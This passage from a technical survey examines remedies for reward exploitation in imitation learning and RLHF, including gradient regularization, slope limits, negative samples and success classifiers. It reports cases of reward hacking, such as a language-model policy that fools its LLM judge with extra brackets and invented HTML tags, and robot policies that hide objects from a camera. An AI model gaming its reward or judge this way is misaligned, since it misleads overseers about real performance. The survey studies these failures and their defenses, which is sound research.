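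The problem that the penalty solved also looks different from exploitation. Blondé and colleagues trace the failure of the unpenalized agents to spikes at the expert's own data points. These errors are on the support, at states the policy is supposed to reach, and the trouble was that the agents couldn't learn from such a reward. An exploiting policy has no such difficulty. To tell the two failures apart one would have to look at the learned return, but both studies evaluate agents only by the task's real reward. (With a discriminator that changes at every step, the learned return would be hard to compare over time anyway.)

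The on-policy results also suggest that the benefit comes from more stable value learning. On-policy agents maximize the same kind of learned reward, so if agents had been exploiting falsely high rewards from unpenalized discriminators, the on-policy agents should have performed worse too. On Ant and HalfCheetah they did not. This is not conclusive, since an on-policy discriminator trains on the current policy's behavior and may correct such errors faster.

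Imitation scores can also fail to reflect differences in reward quality. Orsini and colleagues tested an extra shaping term in the discriminator, which other researchers had introduced to recover reusable rewards. It made little difference to the scores, but they point out that it was designed for another purpose, which their experiments did not test. Spectral normalization and gradient penalties could likewise change how safe a reward is to reuse without changing the scores. Blondé and colleagues tried only one frozen reward, which scores how closely the agent stays to the expert's support. It had no gradient penalty, so their experiments do not compare frozen rewards with and without one.

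### A frozen-reward test that smooths the policy

In language models, the reward usually does stay fixed while the policy trains, so exploitation is easier to observe. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report large gains from a gradient penalty in this setting. The title could suggest a penalty on the reward model, but the method acts on the policy's training. With $\phi$ for the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ for the average learned reward of its responses, the method solves

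$$\max_{\phi}\ J(\phi)-\lambda\,\|\nabla_{\phi}J(\phi)\|^2 .$$

The gradient here is with respect to the policy's weights, not the reward model's input. Training leaves the reward model unchanged and pushes the policy's weights toward a region where small changes to them hardly affect the learned reward.

To avoid differentiating a gradient, Ackermann and colleagues compute $\nabla_\phi J$, move the weights a small step $\varepsilon$ along it, compute the gradient again for the same responses, and divide the difference between the two gradients by $\varepsilon$. The result approximates the direction in which the slope increases fastest, and the update moves in the opposite direction. In one of their experiments, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a negligible increase next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

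Their argument for the method runs from the policy's weights to the reward model's errors. If the learned reward barely changes when the weights change slightly, it should also barely change when the response changes slightly. The policy will then seldom produce two similar responses with very different learned rewards. Such pairs are a sign of error if the true reward is Lipschitz. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L\delta$ between responses within distance $\delta$ of each other, and let $P$ be the probability that two sampled responses are this close and yet differ in learned reward by more than $K$, with $K>L\delta$. The reward model's loss when it predicts which of two responses a judge prefers then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

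$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013.

The inequality shows that many sharp pairs imply an inaccurate reward, but a reward without any sharp pairs can still be wrong. In the one-dimensional example, the learned reward $1+x$ is no steeper than the true reward, so it has no sharp pairs and the bound is zero, however wrong the reward is at $x=5$. The penalty doesn't help in this example either. If the policy picks points at random with mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread, then $J=1+\mu$. Its slope is 1 for every $\mu$, so the penalty subtracts the same amount everywhere and the policy still moves to the right.

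Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favor maxima that are flat but incorrect, and could then even cause exploitation, though they did not see this in their experiments. They also point out that the argument from weights to responses assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model produces discrete text, which has no obvious measure of distance.

The experiments on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, used a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the final responses against reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came from either a rule that checks answer and format or a small language model that grades solutions from 1 to 5. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and the share of correct answers for GSM8K, both in percent, for policies of different sizes. The KL penalty,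 the usual remedy, keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
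| GSM8K with rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K with model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The runs with a model as judge provide the clearest evidence on exploitation. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy in mathematics fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent. For the smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues show that the judge's score climbs steeply while the share of correct answers peaks early and then falls, as the policy learns to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The policy's gradient norm rises as this exploitation begins. With gradient regularization, the judge's score rises less steeply and accuracy ends up much higher.

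Part of that improvement could come from weaker optimization, since a policy that raises the judge's score less also has less opportunity to exploit it. Weaker optimization can't explain all of it, because the regularized policies became far more accurate than the models they started from, and more accurate than policies trained with a KL penalty, which also restrained the judge's score. The AlpacaFarm results provide less evidence about exploitation, because training stopped early based on the win rate, so they measure how good the policies became before any decline.

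In a related experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, Ackermann and colleagues used a set-up closer to that of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model as the true reward. They used a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy, which they found reduces the gradient norm indirectly. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 62.2 percent with the ordinary KL penalty to 78.1 percent with resets. Two of the other three policies also improved, and the fourth fell from 82.5 to 82.0 percent. The ordinary penalty did not match the resets at any strength when they plotted the 1-billion-parameter policy's true reward against its distance from the starting model. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell, and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell with it. This agrees with their theory, but the two falling together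 during training does not show that one caused the other.

Sharp peaks in a reward model are probably not the only cause of exploitation. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work on methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to smooth. The true reward also rose and then fell with these methods.

### Slope limits on the reward model itself

The direct test would be to limit a reward model's slope, freeze the model and then optimize hard against it. Searches of 2025 and 2026 preprints for slope penalties or spectral limits on reward models found no such experiment. The searches did not cover offline model-based optimization, in which an optimizer searches against a fixed learned model, or rewards for image generation, so a test may exist in those areas.

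Recent work on frozen rewards has focused on other remedies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides them into more robust reward models and limits on how the policy may change. Gradient regularization is in the second group. Combining several reward models is common, although *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites findings that these models can make the same errors. For image and video generators, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists remedies such as penalties for uncertain rewards and separate detectors for visual artifacts.

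Some methods change the shape of the reward by transforming its output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes logarithmic transforms of this kind. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposes using as the reward the probability that the reward model would prefer a response to a reference response, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The logistic function has a slope of at most one quarter, so this also reduces the slope of the reward at least fourfold.

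With the expert's state as the reference, the transform turns the reward $1+x$ into $\sigma(x)$. The expert's state now scores 0.5 and $x=5$ scores 0.993. Walking to $x=5$ and staying there still has a higher learned return than staying at the expert's state, 9.1 against 5.0 with $\gamma=0.9$. The transform preserves the order of the rewards, so best-of-$n$ sampling picks the same response. But the gain from going further shrinks. The step from $x=4$ to $x=5$ adds only 0.011, compared with 1 under the original reward, and a moderate KL penalty could outweigh a gain that small. The transform may therefore be useful together with a limit on the policy, although it doesn't correct the ranking of unvisited states.

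Slope limits are hard to test directly on language models, because text has no obvious measure of distance and changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

Simulated robots don't have this problem. In their planning study, Han and colleagues optimized against a frozen discriminator with spectral normalization, but they didn't compare it with an unnormalized one. Blondé and colleagues had trained discriminators with and without a penalty, in simulators where the true reward is known. An experimenter could freeze discriminators like these and compare learned and true returns as new policies train against them. The unpenalized discriminators would have to come from runs in which the agent learned well, as many did in the 2021 study. Otherwise the experiment would again compare a reward that an agent can learn from with one that it can't.

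## Negative samples made by perturbing demonstrations

A limit on slope still allows a reward to rise outside the data. Negative samples lower it there by giving the network low targets, and the easiest way to make them is to add random noise to demonstrated states or actions. In the one-dimensional example, a single sample at $x=0.1$ with a target below 1 rules out the reward $1+x$, which equals 1.1 at that point.

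### A value function that falls with distance

Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) applied this method to a value function in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*. Their robot tasks had a known reward of −1 per step until the robot reached its goal, so the value of a state was minus the number of steps still needed. The demonstrations determine this value only for states the expert visited. The researchers reasoned that if an unvisited state next to a demonstrated one were just as good, the expert would probably have passed through it. Values should therefore fall with distance from the demonstrations, so that a policy that heads for higher values will return to them.

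Let $U$ be the set of states the expert can reach, $\bar s$ the state in $U$ nearest to $s$, and $V_E$ the expert's value function. Up to an error $\delta_V$, the learned value function should satisfy

$$V(s)=V_E(\bar s)-\lambda\|s-\bar s\|.$$

The policy starts from the action chosen by behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action in each state. It considers all actions within $\zeta$ of that action, predicts the next state for each with a learned model of the environment, and takes the action whose predicted next state has the highest $V$.

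Luo and colleagues prove that this policy stays near the demonstrations under three assumptions. First, the cloned policy is nearly right on $U$, and the model's error close to $U$ is at most $\delta_M$. Second, mistakes are correctable: from any state at a small distance $\varepsilon_0\le\varepsilon$ from a demonstrated state, some action within $L_c\varepsilon_0$ of the expert's brings the agent back to within $c\,\varepsilon_0$ of $U$, with $c<1$. (A robot that has fallen off a cliff violates this, as they point out.) Third, the cloned policy, the value functions, the environment and the map from $s$ to $\bar s$ are all Lipschitz. If $\zeta$ is large enough to include the correcting action and

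$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{2L_VL_\Pi L_M\zeta+2\delta_V+2L_V\delta_M}{(1-c)\,\varepsilon},$$

then a policy that starts in $U$ never gets further than $\varepsilon$ from it. Here $L_V$, $L_\Pi$ and $L_M$ are the Lipschitz constants of the value functions, the map to $\bar s$ and the environment's response to actions. The theorem also covers progress. If every expert step raises the value by at least $\rho$ and the errors are small by comparison, the policy gets close to the goal's value within $2|V_E(s_0)|/\rho$ steps. With a reward of −1 per step, that is at most twice as many steps as the expert needs.

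The slope $\lambda$ must be steep because otherwise the policy could gain value by moving faster along the expert's route while drifting away from it. But the condition as printed can be impossible to meet. Suppose the state is a point in the plane, the demonstrations run along a straight line, and each action simply moves the agent, so $L_M=L_\Pi=1$. Getting from distance $\varepsilon$ back to $c\,\varepsilon$ requires changing the action by $(1-c)\varepsilon$, so $\zeta$ must be at least that large. With all errors at zero, the condition becomes $\lambda\ge2L_V$. But the theorem also uses $L_V$ for the learned value function, which falls with slope $\lambda$ away from the line, so $L_V\ge\lambda$ and no positive $\lambda$ satisfies both inequalities.

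The theorem is easy to repair by giving each function its own constant, because the first $L_V$ in the proof concerns only the expert's values on $U$. In the example, $\lambda$ must then be at least twice the slope of the expert's value along the route. The term with the model error still involves the learned function, so the error $\delta_M$ in the predicted next state must also be less than about $(1-c)\varepsilon/2$, which is half the distance a correction gains.

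### What negative samples did for the robot arm

In training, Luo and colleagues draw a demonstrated state $s$, add Gaussian noise to get $\tilde s$, and add the loss

$$\big(\bar V(s)-\lambda\|s-\tilde s\|-V(\tilde s)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of $V$. This treats $s$ as the demonstrated state nearest to $\tilde s$. They justify the shortcut by assuming that the demonstrations fill only a thin sheet in a space of many dimensions, so that noise almost always points away from the sheet. If the demonstrations form a curve in 100 dimensions, on average 1 percent of the noise's squared length lies along the curve. In three dimensions, it is a third. In the experiments the states had only a few coordinates, such as the positions of the arm and the block, so the argument is weaker there.

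They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a block or push it to a target. Training involved no interaction with the environment. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 10 training runs.

| Method | Pick, 100 demonstrations | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
| Full method | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
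| Without negative samples | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
| Search not centred on the cloned action | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| Full method, true environment model | 76.3 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 63.8 |
| True model, search not centred on the cloned action | 51.4 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

Without negative samples, choosing actions by the learned value did worse than plain cloning in every column, as one would expect if maximization finds states whose value is overestimated. The negative samples removed enough of these errors to make the search worthwhile.

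The last two rows suggest that the learned values still have errors further from the demonstrations. Even with the true model, which predicts next states exactly, searching the whole range of actions lowered success on the first task from 76.3 to 51.4 percent. The wider search reaches more distant states, where no negative sample has lowered the value. It is also coarser, because the policy tries only a limited number of random actions, which may explain part of the drop in success. The 2019 experiments recorded only success rates, so we can't check whether the wider search chose states with higher learned values.

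### From visit counts to a reward

Azad and colleagues, in their 2025 article on SR-Reward in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, applied negative samples to a reward network. The reward comes from the successor representation, which describes a state and action by what usually follows. For a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, it is the expected discounted sum of the features along the expert's path:

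$$M(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[M(s',a')\big].$$

This is the same recursion that defines an action value, except that $M$ is a vector. The reward is the Euclidean length of $M$, $r=\|M(s,a)\|_2$. Azad and colleagues interpret this length as a count of how often the expert visits the state-action pair, so a policy that maximizes the reward would seek out what the expert does often.

They take the interpretation from *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018), but that paper ties the norm to visit counts only while the representation is still being learned. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats this qualification. The estimates start at zero and each visit raises them a little, so a low norm marks a state with few visits. Machado and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of one divided by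 the norm, which sent it to unfamiliar states. After convergence, the entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every state, because each time step contributes exactly one visit to some state.

SR-Reward trains for a million steps, so its reward is presumably well past that early phase. Its state features are non-negative and sum to 1, so the state part of $M$ should converge to the same total everywhere. Its Euclidean length can still vary, depending on how similar the future states are to one another. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 128 features, the length is 100 if all future states activate the same single feature and 8.8 if the activation is spread evenly over all the features. An expert holding still would therefore score higher than one moving through varied poses, even if the demonstrations contained both equally often.

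### One training step of SR-Reward

Azad and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Draw a state, its action, the next state and the next action from the demonstrations. An encoder network turns the state into features, and the action is appended to give $\phi(s,a)$.
2. Move $M(s,a)$ towards $\phi(s,a)+\gamma M(s',a')$. A separate loss trains the encoder so that the features and the action predict the next state's features.
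3. Compute the reward $r$ and add the penalty $\max(r-1,0)^2$, a soft upper limit.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every number in the state and the action. Train the reward of the resulting pair $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ towards $\alpha r$, where
$$\alpha=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(s,a)-\phi(\tilde s,\tilde a)\|_2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$
5. Pass both pairs, with their rewards, to the algorithm that trains the policy.

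The policy has no influence on the reward, so nothing corrects the reward in the states the policy visits. In this respect the reward is closer to a frozen reward than to a discriminator, although it keeps changing during training.

The soft limit in step 3 may remove most of the differences between demonstrated pairs. For a single state that repeats forever, ignoring actions, the reward without the penalty would be 100 or 8.8, depending on the features. If the squared error in step 2 is averaged over 128 entries, the two losses balance at rewards of about 1.008 and 1.001. This is only the simplest case, but if full-scale training behaves similarly, the reward is close to 1 on all demonstrated pairs, and the remaining signal is mostly the decline around them.

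### How low the targets are

How strongly the method lowers a reward depends on $\sigma$. The following figures are arithmetic from the published design, since Azad and colleagues don't report the targets that occurred in training. With $\sigma=0.3$, their setting for robot manipulation, a pair at distance 0.03 keeps 72 percent of the demonstrated reward and a pair at distance 0.1 keeps 33 percent. For the running and walking robots of the MuJoCo simulator they used $\sigma=3$. Two lists of non-negative numbers that each sum to 1 can be at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so a change of state alone never sets a target below

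$$\exp(-\sqrt2/9)\approx0.85.$$

When the action stays the same, the network learns to assign the new state at least 85 percent of the expert's reward, however different that state is.

Noise on the action lowers the target further. With Walker2d's 6 action dimensions and $\beta=1$, the noise moves the action by about 2.35 on average, which alone lowers the target to about 77 percent of the reward. The simulated hand used $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$. In a task with 24 action dimensions, the noise moves the action by about 0.49, which lowers the target to half a percent of the reward.

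Both settings have $\sigma=3\beta$, but they differ so much because the formula divides a distance by $\sigma^2$. If we make both the noise and $\sigma$ ten times smaller, the distance shrinks tenfold and $\sigma^2$ a hundredfold, so the exponent becomes ten times larger. Dividing by $\sigma$ instead would avoid this. Azad and colleagues recommend choosing $\beta$ near the median standard deviation of the demonstration data and $\sigma$ at three to seven times $\beta$. This rule doesn't determine how low the targets will be, and their own setting for the ManiSkill2 tasks, $\beta=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.3$, doesn't follow it, since $\sigma$ is ten times $\beta$.

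A target of 85 percent of the expert's reward still ranks the expert's state above the new one, and the policy depends on that ranking. But overestimating the new state's reward by just over 15 percent of the expert's reward is enough to reverse the ranking, and the policy then learns to seek the new state.

### Scores with and without negative samples

Azad and colleagues trained policies with two offline algorithms, f-DVL and SparseQL, on demonstrations from the D4RL collection and on three ManiSkill2 tasks in which a gripper handles objects. The table compares SparseQL with behavioral cloning. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. The ManiSkill2 data contain no rewards, so there was no agent trained on the true reward to compare with.

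| Task | Behavioral cloning | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 85.7 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| Hopper | 108.6 | 110.6 | 109.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 105.6 | 106.2 | 106.0 |
| Walker2d | 73.2 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Door | 76.8 | 78.1 | 104.0 |
| Hammer | 114.2 | 69.9 | 117.5 |
| Pen | 101.7 | 107.1 | 103.5 |
| Relocate | 92.9 | 80.9 | 91.6 |
| PickCube | 93.3 | – | 96.7 |
| StackCube | 53.0 | – | 71.0 |
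| TurnFaucet | 19.7 | – | 47.2 |

These are good imitation results. Training on the learned reward worked about as well as training on the true one for the four walking and running robots, and much better for Door and Hammer, whose hand-written rewards contain abrupt jumps. It also clearly outperformed behavioral cloning on the harder ManiSkill2 tasks. Each figure comes from three training runs, and success varied widely between episodes.

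On most D4RL tasks the scores are also close to those of behavioral cloning, which would make sense if the reward is nearly constant on the demonstrations. With a constant reward, learners of this kind weight all demonstrated actions about equally, and that amounts to cloning. Azad and colleagues don't report a control run with a reward of 1 everywhere, which would show how much the successor representation contributes.

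The SR-Reward paper compares training with and without negative samples on the three ManiSkill2 tasks. Negative samples improved the score in each, and more so in the harder ones. The paper also tests Luo and colleagues' linear decline, applied to the reward instead of the value function. The exponential decline did better, especially on StackCube. The results appear only as plots. Part of the difference may arise because SR-Reward's output is the length of a vector, which can't be negative. A linear target falls below zero beyond some distance, where the network can't match it, while an exponential target always stays positive.

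Azad and colleagues also varied $\sigma$ and $\beta$ on StackCube. Large $\sigma$ hurt performance, as one would expect, since demonstrated and perturbed pairs then get similar rewards. Large $\beta$ also hurt performance, and they suspect this is because samples too far from the demonstrations disturb the training. If so, simply adding more noise won't protect more distant states.

### Whether the policies exploit less

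The scores don't measure exploitation, which would require tracking learned and true return together as optimization pressure increases. In the Relocate task, Azad and colleagues do compare learned returns for expert trajectories with different amounts of added noise. The network trained with negative samples gives clearly lower returns once the noise reaches 0.1, while the network trained without them gives clean and noisy trajectories nearly the same returns until the noise is large. But the negative samples use the same noise level, 0.1, so the comparison mainly confirms that the network learned its training targets. Nobody trained a policy to search for states where the network still fails.

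The choice of checkpoint could also hide exploitation. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers measured the policy's true return over ten episodes, and they reported the best of these 100 or so checkpoints as the final result. A policy that reached a score of 105 early on and then dropped to 40 as it exploited errors in the reward would be reported at about 105. This is a reasonable way to measure how good a policy the method can produce, but it requires access to the true reward.

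The offline algorithms also limit exploitation of errors in the learned reward. Both estimate values from the state-action pairs in their dataset and avoid searching over unseen actions. A policy trained this way is unlikely to reach falsely high rewards far from the demonstrations, with or without negative samples.

In step 5, the perturbed pairs also enter the policy's training data, each with the next state from the original demonstration. The policy is therefore trained on states near each demonstrated one, in which the agent took roughly the expert's action and reached the same next state as the expert. Such data can make a policy steadier near the demonstrations even if the rewards are useless. Removing the negative samples presumably removes this extra data too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data on the policy from the effect of the negative samples on the reward.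 An experimenter could separate them by keeping the perturbed pairs in the policy's data and giving them the full reward.

The borrowed next state also makes a deviation look less harmful than it is. Suppose each step on the expert's path has a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so staying on the path has a value of 100. A perturbed pair with a reward of 0.33 then has a value of $0.33+0.99\times100=99.33$, because the data show the agent back on the path one step later. In the environment, the deviation may last much longer.

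### Good states the expert never visited

Both methods assume that states near the demonstrations are worse than the demonstrated states. This is plausible for a skilled expert with many demonstrations. With few demonstrations, many good states are missing from the data by chance. If the expert's data contain two parallel tracks 0.1 apart, noise around one track produces samples on the other, and the network is trained on the same states with both a target of 33 percent and a demonstrated reward of 100. Azad and colleagues expect such collisions to be rare in high-dimensional spaces. The assumption also fails for careless demonstrators, because the method treats good and bad demonstrations alike.

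States that lead back to the demonstrations are a harder case. After a small push, a robot has to pass through states that the expert never needed. A reward that falls with distance from the demonstrations usually helps, since it rises as the robot returns. But it penalises the robot when it has to move further away before it can return. For example, a car that has stopped crookedly in a parking space has to pull out before it can try again, and the reward falls with every metre it pulls out.

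Luo and colleagues warn against penalizing unseen actions, because an agent that has left the demonstrated path needs an action the expert never took to correct its course. They therefore lower the value of unseen states only. SR-Reward perturbs states and actions together, so it also penalizes these corrections. This does less harm than lowering an action value would, because higher rewards later can make up for a low reward now.

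How much this matters depends on how long the correction takes. Suppose a disturbance leaves the agent 0.1 away from the path, the rewards follow the decay formula with $\sigma=0.3$, and distances in feature space equal physical ones. If the agent stays there and takes the expert's action, it earns 0.33 per step, or 3.3 in total with $\gamma=0.9$. If it instead takes an action that differs from the expert's by 0.1 and returns it to the path at once, it earns 0.21 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 9.2. But a correction that takes $k$ steps with almost no reward earns only $10\times0.9^k$ in total. This is more than 3.3 only when $k$ is at most ten, so a policy that maximizes this reward would skip longer corrections.

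### Distant states and the online test

Both the argument for lower values and the training apply only near the demonstrations. Noise with $\beta=1$ on the 23 state and action dimensions of Walker2d almost always moves a pair between 3 and 7 units from the original. At greater distances, the loss does not constrain the reward. Luo and colleagues can ignore distant states because their policy starts on the expert's path and stays close to the cloned actions, but a policy without these restrictions may reach them.

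A reward that falls near the data can rise again further out. Suppose $M$ has a single entry, and training on negative samples near $x=0$ gives $M=1-x$. The reward is the length of $M$, so it is $|1-x|$. It falls from 1 at the expert's state, $x=0$, to 0 at $x=1$, then rises to 4 at $x=5$.

The real encoder prevents this unlimited growth by normalizing its features. Far along any ray, each feature of a ReLU network grows linearly, so dividing the features by their sum makes them settle at fixed proportions. For a given action, the reward then levels off too, though possibly at a value higher than the expert's reward.

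Azad and colleagues expect large errors far from the demonstrations, and they tested the effect of these errors on HalfCheetah. They trained SR-Reward offline, then used it as the reward for a million training steps of TD3, a standard algorithm that learns by acting in the environment. This is a much harder test than the offline experiments because TD3 chooses its own actions and at first behaves nothing like the expert. Negative samples helped somewhat, but the policies still performed much worse than those TD3 learned from the true reward.

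This is the closest thing to a frozen-reward test of perturbed demonstrations, and it only modestly supports the claim that they curb exploitation. Azad and colleagues report the true return but not the learned one, and only for a single task. The policy may have found states with falsely high rewards, or the reward may have given it too little guidance to learn from. The published setting for this task is also mild, at $\sigma=3$. A HalfCheetah action consists of 6 numbers, each between −1 and 1, so the decay formula never goes below 57 percent within those limits, even for a completely different state and the opposite action. A steeper decay might have worked better near the demonstrations, but it would not have changed the distant states.

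## Negative samples from policy visits, human labels and unlabeled data

Perturbed demonstrations provide negative samples only near the expert's path. To lower the reward farther from that path, researchers have used states the policy visits, states a person labels, and recordings of unknown quality.

### Success classifiers and the states that fool them

For many robot tasks, showing the finished result is easier than demonstrating how to reach it. The user supplies pictures of successful outcomes, such as a mug on a coaster, and usually some pictures of failures, which are the negative samples. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the reward for a state $s$ is $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$.

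A policy can earn a high reward from such a network in states unlike any of the pictures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) shows examples from simulated robots. In one, an arm that was supposed to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In another, an arm that was supposed to stack blocks hid them all from the camera. In a third, a two-legged robot held a walking pose without moving. The networks in these examples predicted a numerical reward instead of success or failure, but a classifier trained on pictures has the same weakness.

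Singh and colleagues write that exploitation depends strongly on the choice of negatives, and that avoiding it requires negatives that cover the entire state space. Nobody can supply that many, since ten values for each of Walker2d's 17 state numbers already make $10^{17}$ combinations. The claim is too strong if taken literally, because the negatives only need to cover states that a policy can reach, and a classifier may generalize from one failure to similar ones. But a user who photographs failures in advance is unlikely to think of an arm that blocks the camera.

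### Policy visits as negatives

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, let the policy find the negatives. In each round, their algorithm runs the policy, labels everything it did as negative, retrains the classifier and updates the policy. This is the retraining used in adversarial imitation, with examples of the desired outcome in place of full demonstrations. The classifier has the form

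$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's known probability of the action and $\log p_\theta$ serves as the reward. If the policy's data become indistinguishable from the examples, the best $D$ is one half, and $p_\theta$ then equals $\pi(a\mid s)$ instead of dropping to zero.

Fu and colleagues also offer a different objective for the policy, the probability that success happens at least once in the episode. A cleaning robot rewarded for every piece of dirt it picks up could dump the dirt and pick it up again, but under this objective repetition adds little. However, the objective is sensitive to small classifier errors. If the classifier gives success probability $p_t$ at step $t$, the probability of at least one success is $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$. Waiting for 50 steps in a failure state with $p_t=0.1$ yields 99.5 percent, whereas reaching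 a true success with $p_t=0.9$ on the last step, after steps with $p_t=0$, yields only 90 percent.

Using policy visits as negatives requires many positive examples, about 50,000 pictures for image-based tasks according to Singh and colleagues. The set of positives is fixed, so if it is smaller, the classifier can memorize it and reject everything else.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

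Singh and colleagues reduce the number of pictures needed by asking a person for labels during training. At fixed intervals, their program picks the state with the highest predicted success probability among those visited since the last query. The person labels it as a success or not, and the program adds the answer to the training data. They first tried the usual method of asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, but it worked poorly. In the one-dimensional example, that method would ask about a state between $x=-1$ and $x=0$, where the two labels meet. Choosing the highest-scoring state would lead the program to ask about $x=5$ instead, which can reveal a false positive that the policy would exploit.

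They then combined the queries with policy visits, using every visited state as a negative. A "no" answer therefore changes nothing, while a "yes" adds the state to the positives. The state also remains among the negatives, but training draws it far more often as one of at most 155 positives than as one of many thousands of negatives.

The 2019 experiments used a real robot arm that received only camera images, with 80 pictures of successful outcomes per task. The table gives success rates in percent over ten trials.

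| Task | Queries | Robot time | Fixed classifier | Queries only | Policy visits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

The person labeled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. Results were similar in simulated tasks, with five training runs per method, and the combined method was the most reliable. Some of the benefit may come from smoothing, because Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blended images (mixup). In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt pushing.

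Success rates alone can't show whether the policy exploited the fixed classifier. The successful classifiers kept training throughout, so the results also don't show whether one would be safe once frozen. In offline inverse reinforcement learning, a person can label only recorded states, which may not include those where a later policy will encounter an error in the learned reward.

### Successes labeled as failures

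As a policy improves, more of the states it visits are successes, but the classifier still trains on them as failures. These false negatives would do little harm to an ideal classifier. If a share $\eta$ of the policy's states are successes that look just like the expert's, and training weights expert and policy data equally, the best output is $1/(1+\eta)$ on a success and 0 on a failure. The output on a success falls from 1 to 0.5 as the policy improves, but successes still rank above failures.

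A real network is trained on a limited number of expert examples and can lower its loss further by memorizing them or by relying on irrelevant details such as the lighting. Xu and Denil measured this on the lifting task by testing an ordinary discriminator on expert demonstrations held out of training. Its success rating for the training demonstrations stayed high, but its rating for the held-out ones fell as the policy learned. A policy that lifted the object correctly would therefore have received less and less reward.

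Their remedy is to treat the policy's data as unlabeled, a mixture of successes and failures. Let $R_1(P)$ be the classifier's average loss on the expert's examples, and $R_0(P)$ its average loss if those same examples had the label "failure". Let $R_0(U)$ be the loss when all unlabeled data have that label, and $R_0(N)$ the loss on the true failures among them, which nobody has identified. Because a share $\eta$ of the unlabeled data are successes,

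$$R_0(U)=\eta R_0(P)+(1-\eta)R_0(N).$$

Solving for the last term gives the positive-unlabeled loss, which needs no labeled failures:

$$\eta R_1(P)+R_0(U)-\eta R_0(P).$$

The subtracted term cancels, on average, the penalty for giving high scores to the policy's successes. But a network can make this term arbitrarily large, which creates a new problem. With $\eta=0.5$ and the logarithmic loss, a network that outputs 0.9 on every success and 0.1 on every failure has a loss of 0.105. A network that has memorized the expert's examples, and outputs 0.99 on them and 0.01 on all policy data, has a lower loss of −2.29.

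The true failures cannot have a negative loss, so Xu and Denil use a version that limits the difference:

$$\eta R_1(P)+\max\big(-\beta,\ R_0(U)-\eta R_0(P)\big),$$

where $\beta\ge 0$ is a small tolerance. Limiting the difference is not sufficient, because with $\beta=0$ the memorizing network still has the lower loss, 0.005. The training algorithm therefore takes a step that raises the difference again whenever it drops below $-\beta$. (The logarithmic form printed in the paper swaps the expert and policy terms, so anyone implementing the method should start from the general form above.)

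### The assumed share of successes

The loss relies on two assumptions. The expert's examples must represent the policy's successes, so a policy that succeeds in a new way may still count as failing. The experimenter must also know $\eta$. Xu and Denil choose a fixed value by trial and error, although they note that the true value rises as the policy improves.

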